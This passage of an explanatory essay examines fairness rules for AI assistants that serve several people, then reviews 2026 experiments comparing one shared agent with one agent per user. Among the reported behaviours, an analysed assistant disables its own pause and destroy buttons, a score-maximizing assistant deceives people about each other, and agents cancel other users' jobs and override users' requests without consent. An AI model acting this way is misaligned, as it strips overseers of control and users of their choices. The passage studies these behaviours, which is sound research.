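With ξ = 1, this protects Ben against one other person's gain but not against the combined gains of two people. If two colleagues each go from two options to five, the score rises even though Ben has lost his only choice. To protect him, ξ must be at least 4.4 against 20 colleagues and about 20 against a million people.

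The guarantee also depends on how much power the others start with. If Ana has no power and Ben has one bit, then for every ξ the rule favours taking Ben's bit away whenever this gives Ana more than one bit. Anonymity makes this unavoidable, because the result is the original situation with the names swapped and some extra power for Ana.

A person with less than one bit has even weaker protection. If Ana and Ben each have half a bit, the assistant can raise the score by removing all of Ben's control, as long as it gives Ana enough additional control. This can happen with the two temperature dials.

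### Dividing a resource

Suppose an assistant divides a resource between two people, and any given amount would give either of them the same number of bits of power. Heitzig and Potham show that the rule favours an equal split if each extra unit adds no more power than the last. Money might work this way. In one of their models, the world has many yes-or-no features, and each unit of money pays someone to set one feature as the buyer wishes instead of by coin toss. The best split is equal, even if some kinds of goal count for more than others.

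The best split is still equal if extra units add somewhat more power than earlier ones, but not if power rises steeply enough. For example, with one unit to divide and ξ = 1, the best split gives everything to one person if f(m) = m². If f(m) = m² + 0.1 ln m, it gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

Things that work only together can produce this steep rise. Suppose an archive has eight rooms and opens only to someone with two keycards. If Ana and Ben each hold one card, neither can get in and the score is −1. If one of them holds both, that person has three bits and the score is −0.17. Under the rule, one person therefore gets both cards, but anonymity doesn't determine which one. If Ana gets them, a larger ξ wouldn't help Ben, since he has no power whether the cards are split or Ana holds both. He would need a turn with the cards or an agreement that Ana will open the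 door for him.

### Scoring the switches, rooms and dials

The table applies the rule with ξ = 1 to the earlier examples, using empowerment as the measure of individual power. The last column gives the empowerment of whichever person has less.

| Arrangement | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Fairness score | Lower of the two (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four switches, two each | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Four switches, three for Ana | 3 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
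| Four switches, all Ana's | 4 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Eight rooms, four each | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Eight rooms, seven for Ana | 2.81 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Eight rooms, shared | 2.81 | 2.81 | 1.81 | 2.81 |
| Two dials, taking turns | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two dials, Ben's locked | 2 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Two dials, both in use | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0.48 |

The fairness score improves on a plain sum most clearly with the switches, where every division gives the same sum but the score is highest when each person has two. With the dials, the score also breaks the tie between taking turns and locking one dial permanently.

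If the two people can't take turns, for example because the room needs one setting for a single short meeting, the rule ranks locking a dial above letting both people act. Ben loses less than half a bit, too little for the protection of a last bit to apply. The ranking reverses only when ξ is above about 1.9.

Heitzig and Potham have the assistant choose its actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, because their measure may contain errors that strict maximization would exploit. The parameter β sets how strongly the assistant favors better-scoring actions. With β = 5 and a single decision between locking Ana's dial, locking Ben's and locking neither, each lock is about twice as likely as leaving both dials free. One person therefore loses all control about four times in five, and Ana and Ben are equally likely to be that person.

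The score for taking turns depends on whether the assistant combines moments or people first. The table's scores apply the rule to each person's average bits over a full cycle. Heitzig and Potham's objective combines the people at each moment and then combines the moments. If an assistant combined them in this order and measured only what people can do right now, one person would have two bits and the other none at every moment, so taking turns would score −0.32, no better than a permanent lock. Their measure partly avoids this because it counts goals that people can reach later, including after their turn comes. They also describe a version that combines each person's power over time before comparing people, which can favour turns directly if ξ is high enough.

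### Helping the worst-off person first

An assistant could instead maximize the power of whoever has least, a rule known as maximin. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) mentions maximin and the sum as possible objectives for a robot that learns what several people want and acts for all of them. Heitzig and Potham's rule approaches maximin as ξ grows, and ranks options almost as the sum does as ξ approaches zero.

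Maximin leaves both dials working when turns are impossible, because 0.48 bits is better than none. But it ignores everyone except the worst-off person. Suppose Ben has one bit and Ana has six, and the assistant can give him another tenth of a bit by taking four from her. Maximin accepts this, while Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ = 1 rejects it. If one person in the building is asleep and has no power no matter what the assistant does, maximin gives the assistant no reason to help anyone else. With the fairness score, the sleeper adds the same penalty to every option, so the assistant can still compare what happens to the others.

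### A floor for everyone except the user

Both maximin and the fairness score treat the user as one person among many. A floor rule lets an assistant favour its user within limits. It maximizes Ana's empowerment while keeping Ben's at or above a minimum. With a floor of one bit, Ana gets three of the four switches or six of the eight rooms, and they take turns with the dials. If they can't take turns, no option in the table satisfies the rule. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints on power can leave an assistant with no permitted action. A floor of 0.4 bits would solve this by leaving both dials on, so whether Ben has any say in the temperature depends on the floor chosen.

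The floor could be the same for everyone or equal to what each person had before the assistant arrived. A floor based on what people had before would prevent the losses that Yang and colleagues found when an assistant served only its user, if the assistant measured them correctly. But it would also preserve existing inequality. If Ana already has all four switches, Ben's floor is zero and the assistant can leave him with none. Either floor, if measured in bits, protects the number of options Ben has but not the particular ones he needs. The assistant could take the only quiet room from him and open two noisy ones instead.

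Heitzig and Potham suggest a related constraint. An assistant could take any action to serve its current user, provided the expected long-term score was at least as good as if today's score continued forever. This sets a minimum for the group's score, but protecting each person would require a minimum for each person's power. If Ana has one switch and Ben has three, an assistant working for Ana could move two of his to her. The score would stay at 0.68, so the constraint would allow the move, even though Ben would go from eight patterns of light to two.

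### What people could gain by misrepresenting themselves

People may have a reason to mislead an assistant if its decisions depend on what it learns about them. Suppose Ana likes a room at 20 degrees and Ben likes it at 24, and an assistant watches what each of them sets and uses the average. If both are honest, it chooses 22. If Ben sets 28 while Ana stays honest, it chooses 24, which is what he wants. Ana can respond by setting a lower temperature than she likes, and both end up exaggerating.

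Fickinger and colleagues studied this with a robot that observes two people's routes through a grid and infers one reward from them. The second person liked two kinds of cell almost equally. When the first person also liked one of these kinds, the second did best by taking their own ideal route. But if the first person liked only a third kind, the conflict between them gave the second an incentive to take a misleading route instead.

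No procedure removes this incentive in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from demonstrations requiring little sacrifice from people. For everyone to have a best way to act regardless of what the others do, the robot must let one person choose, consider only two possible outcomes, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds.

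In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people have less reason to mislead the robot when doing so means giving up something they value. They considered three people voting on three alternatives, where voting for an alternative could also directly benefit the voter. Without that direct benefit, a third of the possible preferences gave someone a reason to vote dishonestly. When people valued the direct benefit as much as the result of the vote, that share fell to a ninth.

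A fairness rule that favors people with less power gives everyone a reason to hide what they can do. Ben can't sway the assistant by exaggerating a preference, because it measures power and not what people want, but he can mislead it about his abilities. Suppose the assistant divides four shared switches between Ana and Ben, and Ben has two more of his own. If it knows about Ben's private switches, it gets the highest fairness score by giving Ana three shared switches and Ben one, which leaves each of them with three bits. If Ben hides his private switches, the assistant divides the shared ones equally, and he has four bits to Ana's two. Hiding them would gain him nothing if the assistant used a plain sum instead.

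If the assistant learns what Ben can do by watching him, he can keep his private switches secret only by not using them. While it watches, he can use only two switches, one fewer than if he had been honest. After it stops, he can use one more than if he had been honest. Deception therefore benefits him if the division lasts longer than the observation, so an assistant could discourage it by continuing to watch and revising its decisions. That would mean more surveillance of people who may never have agreed to it. Fickinger and colleagues proved their results for preferences, and nobody seems to have tested how people would behave towards an assistant that measures their power.

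### Taking from the strong

With ξ = 1, the rule can require very large sacrifices from powerful people. Suppose Ana has 1,024 options and Ben has two. The rule would cut Ana to six options to give Ben a third one. A plain sum would justify the same gain for Ben only if Ana kept at least 683 options.

The rule wouldn't take power from Ana just to make her and Ben equal, because the score falls if she loses power and nobody gains. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights. But the rule takes much more from Ana than Ben's minimum requires, since he already had a choice.

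A designer can reduce these demands by lowering ξ, but this weakens protection for people with little power. With ξ = 0.5, Ana would keep at least 39 of her 1,024 options, but the assistant would also take away Ben's last choice if this let one other person go from two options to six. A separate floor can protect that last choice without committing the assistant to equalize everything above the floor.

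### Ownership and consent

Anonymity also means the history of a situation doesn't matter. Even if Ana paid for the fourth switch, or Ben gave it to her, an assistant that follows the rule still has a reason to move it back to him. Likewise, an assistive robot that follows the rule has a reason to help a healthy visitor who would gain more from its help than the patient who bought it.

Heitzig and Potham's objective gives such claims some indirect protection. They expect the assistant to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, because people plan on others following those norms too. If everyone in an office treats desks as belonging to the people who sit at them, an assistant that reassigned desks every hour would ruin many plans. The assistant would respect ownership to avoid ruining plans, not because Ana has a right to her desk, so it would have much less reason to leave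 a possession alone if nobody else's plans depended on it.

The assistant also needs a rule about consent, because a measure of power doesn't always distinguish giving something up from having it taken. If Ben lends Ana his dial and can take it back whenever he likes, he keeps most of his power. If he sells it, the money may let him reach other goals, so the measure may show no loss. But if he freely gives it away for good, his power falls just as it would if the assistant had taken the dial from him.

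### Raising power with false beliefs

An assistant that maximizes the fairness score may have a reason to deceive people about each other. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. The table gives each person's probability of success.

| Ana | Ben | Ana succeeds | Ben succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
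| Cooperates | Defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other. If both know what the other will do, one defects and the other cooperates, so the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a one-in-three chance. If the assistant deceives each into believing that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. With ξ = 1 and ζ = 2, the deception raises the score from −3.32 to −1.83. It would also raise the score if the two people's power were simply added, so the problem isn't specific to fairness rules.

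Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the assistant for any gap between what people believe about each other and how they behave. They also say it isn't clear that the deception is undesirable, since it increases the two people's combined power. But people who later discover the deception may stop believing the assistant, and it would then be less able to help them coordinate honestly. Their example covers a single encounter, so it leaves out this loss of trust.

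People may also lose control over the assistant itself. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually disables the destroy button, because a person who destroyed it would lose its help permanently. In a simulation where its help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 on Heitzig and Potham's scale, it left the pause button working only if the chance of the person pressing it at any step was below about one in eleven. The analysis covers only one person. In an office, the assistant would also have to weigh a bystander's wish to pause it against the help it gave everyone else.

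### One person and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham's only experiment so far used a small grid with one simulated person, one robot and a locked door. The robot learned to maximize the person's power without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the measure of individual power can produce useful help, but an experiment with one person can't test the rule for combining several people's power.

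In their August 2026 paper, they announce a companion paper that will cover estimating the measures in larger environments and testing the approach. The companion does not seem to have appeared by early December. Yang and colleagues' Disempower-Grid would be a natural first test. Running the fairness score, maximin and a floor on the same layouts would show how much the user loses under each and how often each still leaves the bystander trapped.

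## Is the contest milder with one shared assistant or with one for each person?

A fairness rule needs one assistant that serves everyone the rule covers. If Ana and Ben each have their own assistant, neither assistant weighs one person's loss against the other's gain, and two agents that each maximize their own empowerment can settle into behaviour that leaves both with less. In 2026, several research groups studied a related problem in experiments with language-model agents that shared budgets, calendars and servers. The experiments measured completed tasks and satisfied requests, not empowerment, and the agents hadn't been trained to maximize empowerment. The results are therefore indirect evidence about rivalrous control, but they show how agents interfere with each other.

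### Four shared workplaces

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has their own agent. The comparison used up to five models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max) and 77 scenarios in four environments.

In the API-key environment, 4, 8 or 16 researchers have jobs running overnight on a shared token budget that can't cover them all. In the merge queue, four programmers each want a fix merged before a software release, but their agents share one or two test machines. In the clinic, urgent patients call on a fully booked day, so an agent must move a routine appointment to fit one in. Each caller has their own agent, which makes teams of 17 to 52. In the personal-assistant environment, 4, 8 or 16 people place one food order or make one booking,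 and one of them has a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table gives results for the two Claude models, using teams whose agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value of the outcome as a percentage of the highest achievable value. The clinic rows give the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the displaced patient also had a booking. The last row gives the share of runs that honoured the request.

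| Environment | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Personal assistant | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The coordinator did better in every row, but it also had more information. It received every user's request, and in the personal-assistant environment it could read everyone's notes. The clinic results suggest that this advantage matters more for some models than for others. When a patient's facts arrived in a single call, the gap nearly closed for Sonnet 5 and both GPT models, but it stayed at about ten points or more for Opus 5 and Qwen. The researchers had also selected clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle, which favors the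 coordinator in that comparison.

Messaging helped in the API-key environment, where teams that couldn't communicate reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams without messaging did better than those with it, 81% to 70% on the runs the researchers compared. Even without messaging, agents there could see the shared calendar and one another's notes on patients.

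### Agents that stall and agents that take over

In the API-key environment, every job starts automatically. If the jobs together exceed the rate limit, the system discards interrupted work and charges for redoing it. Unless someone stops some of the jobs, much of the budget goes on work that never finishes.

In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted during the night. In teams of sixteen, only 10% did, or fewer than two agents per team. For one of the GPT models, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored lower, and Paliskara and colleagues found that low participation, late starts and especially spending on unfinished jobs accompanied the lower scores. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so the link between team size and these results is only an association.

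Other agents acted too freely. The tools let any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because somebody had to stop some jobs. So the group's score can rise when one user's agent takes control from another user. A Claude model judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's.

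In the personal-assistant environment, an agent edited the order or booking against the user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs. One user with coeliac disease had asked the group not to spend its budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain sides were enough. An agent that ordered him a certified dish would be overriding him, even though he'd get a bigger dinner. The researchers then gave the agents house rules, including one against changing another person's items without asking. Sonnet 5 teams overrode requests less often, but Opus 5 teams did so about as often as before. With both models, more than 90% of the overriding edits to someone else's items still came before any message from that person's agent.

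### Even outcomes and valuable outcomes

Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the API-key results were spread over four users. They used the Jain index, which for n people with results x₁ to xₙ is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}$$

With four people, the evenness score is 1 if everyone does equally well and 0.25 if one person gets everything. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

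A high index isn't always what the users need. In one scenario, four users want work that would take 288 million tokens, but their budget is 100 million. One has 40 jobs for an executive review on Monday, another has ten runs for a paper, the third has routine tests, and the fourth has a build that can wait until Friday. The budget could cover all 40 review jobs and five of the paper's runs. By the researchers' scoring, the first user would get all the value they wanted, the second 82%, and the other two nothing. The index would be 0.49, although a sensible manager might well choose this plan.

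### Can separate agents follow a common plan?

Paliskara and colleagues next gave the Claude API-key teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, while each user kept their own agent. Every version of the team with a lead beat the leaderless team at every size. With four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator. The coordinator's only instruction was "Do your best for everyone", so this result partly reflects the lead's clearer instructions.

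A lead does not always help. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead that had no guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. When the researchers told every Opus 5 agent the release manager's priority order, the team scored 97% without a lead, compared with 79% for a coordinator that had not been given the order. Each scenario had only five runs, but the effect is large.

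In the group orders, allowing only a lead agent to check out did no better than running the same episode again, because agents placed orders before reading their messages. The request had reached the ordering agent's inbox in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, it honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when those runs were simply repeated.

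Separate agents can therefore recover much of what they lose if something supplies the missing priority or message. But the group score can rise under very different arrangements of control. It rose in two versions of the API-key experiment. In one, the lead only advised, and the users' agents kept their tools. In the other, only the lead could change anything, and the users' agents could only ask it to act.

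### Scarcity and agents that move together

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a simpler contest in which seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them. Each agent runs a very small language model, such as GPT-2, which predicts the next number of users from the recent ones. A program turns that prediction into the probability that the agent will try to use the resource. The agents aren't given the resource's capacity or the number of other agents.

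Johnson compared five kinds of population by their overload, the share of rounds in which more agents tried to use the resource than it could serve. In the simplest, each agent decided whether to try by an independent coin flip. The others added learning, a mixture of models, or both, and the most elaborate also had a rule for forming groups.

When capacity was below about half the population, the coin-flippers had the least overload. Above that, the mixed populations that learned did best, with almost no overload. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

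This happens because agents who respond alike act together, so identical learners can all rush in at once. The most elaborate population usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Three agents arriving together overload a resource that serves two, but not one that serves four. Johnson's program included the grouping rule, so this experiment doesn't show that agents would form such groups by themselves.

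The coin-flippers also had an advantage, because Johnson set their probability of trying to the capacity divided by the population. No other agents were given this rate. With a capacity of two, it produces an overload in 32% of rounds. The overload rate also doesn't count unused capacity, so a population that never used the resource would get a perfect score. When capacity was plentiful, the most elaborate population had low overload partly because only three or four agents tried to use the resource, even when it could have served more.

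Johnson reports that some individuals benefit while the group fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, 92% of rounds in the most elaborate population ended in overload, yet agents that followed their model's prediction won 84% of rounds. But an agent also wins by holding back during an overload, and these agents must have won at least three quarters of all rounds that way. So they were good at avoiding the crowd but rarely got the resource.

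Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models, which are now also out of date. Groups of three or four overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds with the larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. Choosing randomly at the right rate would overload it in 26% to 31% of rounds in two of the settings. The comparison between model sizes was not fully controlled, so the gap may have causes other than size. Mori and Johnson argue that agents with the same history and similar reasoning reach the same decision, and that some unpredictability makes the group safer.

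*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of over-demand from monopolization, in which a few agents capture most of a resource. Monopolization moves control from some agents to others, while over-demand can destroy it, as with the two temperature dials.

Agents don't always demand too much. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents whose goals spanned several rounds tended to cooperate in games not framed as zero-sum, and they often reasoned about fairness. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents with only individual goals overdrew a shared reserve, although their instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply. How designers state the goal probably matters as much as scarcity does.

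### Nine jobs and two servers

Agents can also crowd one option when doing so isn't even in their own interest. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents choose between two servers, A and B. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine agents each had one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. A could complete six jobs and B two, so if m agents chose A and b chose B, the number of completed jobs was

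$$C(m,b) = \min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

The researchers showed every agent a record of a successful job on A. Four of the five models then sent nearly every request to A, which completed about six jobs while B sat idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

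Self-interest doesn't explain the agents' choices. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B. But all nine had received identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, so none had a reason to act differently from the rest.

Ezaki and colleagues then put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group got the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

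| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The figures are the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight. Sol chose A about 73% of the time in both conditions with numbers. The agents in a group split between the servers when they had different numbers, but whole groups tended to switch together when they had the same number, and the groups that mostly chose B completed only two to four jobs. Haiku agents did not use the numbers and spread out only when they had an explicit rule.

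Crowding does no harm if there is enough room or time. Sending everything to A lost no work when only six jobs remained or when agents had a second chance to submit.

The example also shows that an agent can have full control over a task's result and still often fail at the task. Suppose Ana's agent is one of the nine and the other eight choose A. Her agent can choose B, which guarantees that her job finishes, or wait, which guarantees that it doesn't, so it has one bit of empowerment over the result. If it always chooses A instead, it has no effective empowerment, and her job fails a third of the time.

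### What a shared assistant gains and risks

A shared assistant could send seven jobs to A and two to B and complete eight every time. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI of this kind but didn't test one. It wouldn't need to guess what other agents will do, and it could resolve conflicts between two people's plans before either plan started.

The users would still conflict, since nine jobs don't fit into eight places. The shared assistant has to decide whose job fails, and the users may have no say. Ben can replace his own agent if it serves him badly, but he'd need the others' agreement to replace a shared one.

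Current models are also unreliable at choosing between users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on conflicting instructions, access to private information and scheduling meetings. In one test, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt work on a new model and an engineer tells it to continue. Even the best models often failed to keep stable priorities when users disagreed, and they disclosed more private information as conversations went on. A shared assistant may therefore reveal Ben's reasons for wanting a room while trying to decide who gets it.

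Yang, Zhu and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively. Ana could then gain control just by sounding more certain than Ben. But their test of conflicting instructions fixes the rule in advance, with higher authority generally prevailing, so it measures whether a model follows a given rule. The rules for combining people's power are meant to settle questions like whether that rule is fair to the engineer.

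### Measuring each person's control

None of these experiments shows whether people keep more empowerment with a shared assistant or with separate ones, but researchers could measure it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for estimating the effective empowerment of agents that read and write text, averaged over the states an agent passes through. The outcome is the agent's state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers of steps more likely.

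Counting how often each state follows each action works badly with text, because one state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues instead convert the text into lists of numbers that capture its meaning. They train a program to pick the true later observation from among others, once given only the current observation and once given the action as well. They estimate effective empowerment by how much the action improves the program's scores.

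In small text games where the researchers could calculate the right answer, the estimates ranked situations well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. On a shopping website's administration pages, an agent had to find a password and log in. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is an approximation error, but the method still identified the moment when the agent gained access to much more of the site.

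The method can give high scores for variety that isn't useful control. In a customer-service test, weaker models invented invalid commands, and the many different error messages that resulted raised their scores. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is a serious gap when agents negotiate.

To compare shared and separate assistants, researchers would need to redefine the input and the outcome. The input should be Ana's instructions rather than the coordinator's actions, because those actions serve everyone at once and don't show how much control she has. The outcome should cover only what matters to her, such as her own jobs. Otherwise, an agent that cancelled everyone else's work would seem to give her a lot of control. The experiment would vary her instructions at random and measure how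 much her results reveal about them.

In the personal-assistant runs with Opus 5, the coordinator honoured the user's request 88% of the time and the team did so 44% of the time. If a user makes the request half the time, and the order never matches it when they don't, the result would carry roughly 0.72 bits about the user's instruction with the coordinator and 0.27 bits with the team. The second assumption is untested because nobody ran the scenarios without the request. The calculation also covers only one person. To find out whether users' control is rivalrous, researchers would have to vary everyone's instructions and see whether an arrangement that raises one person's figure lowers another's.

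Researchers would also have to estimate empowerment itself, because an agent that does nothing all night could still have cancelled any job on the system. To do this, they would have to prompt the agent to try a wide range of actions and search for the mixture of actions that best determines its user's results.

This could take a lot of compute. Running 74 of the scenarios once each with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per run on average, and Song and colleagues used at least 800 runs for each of their small text games. Researchers could start with a yes-or-no request in a four-person food order, which would take less compute because they could count how often the order changes when the request does.
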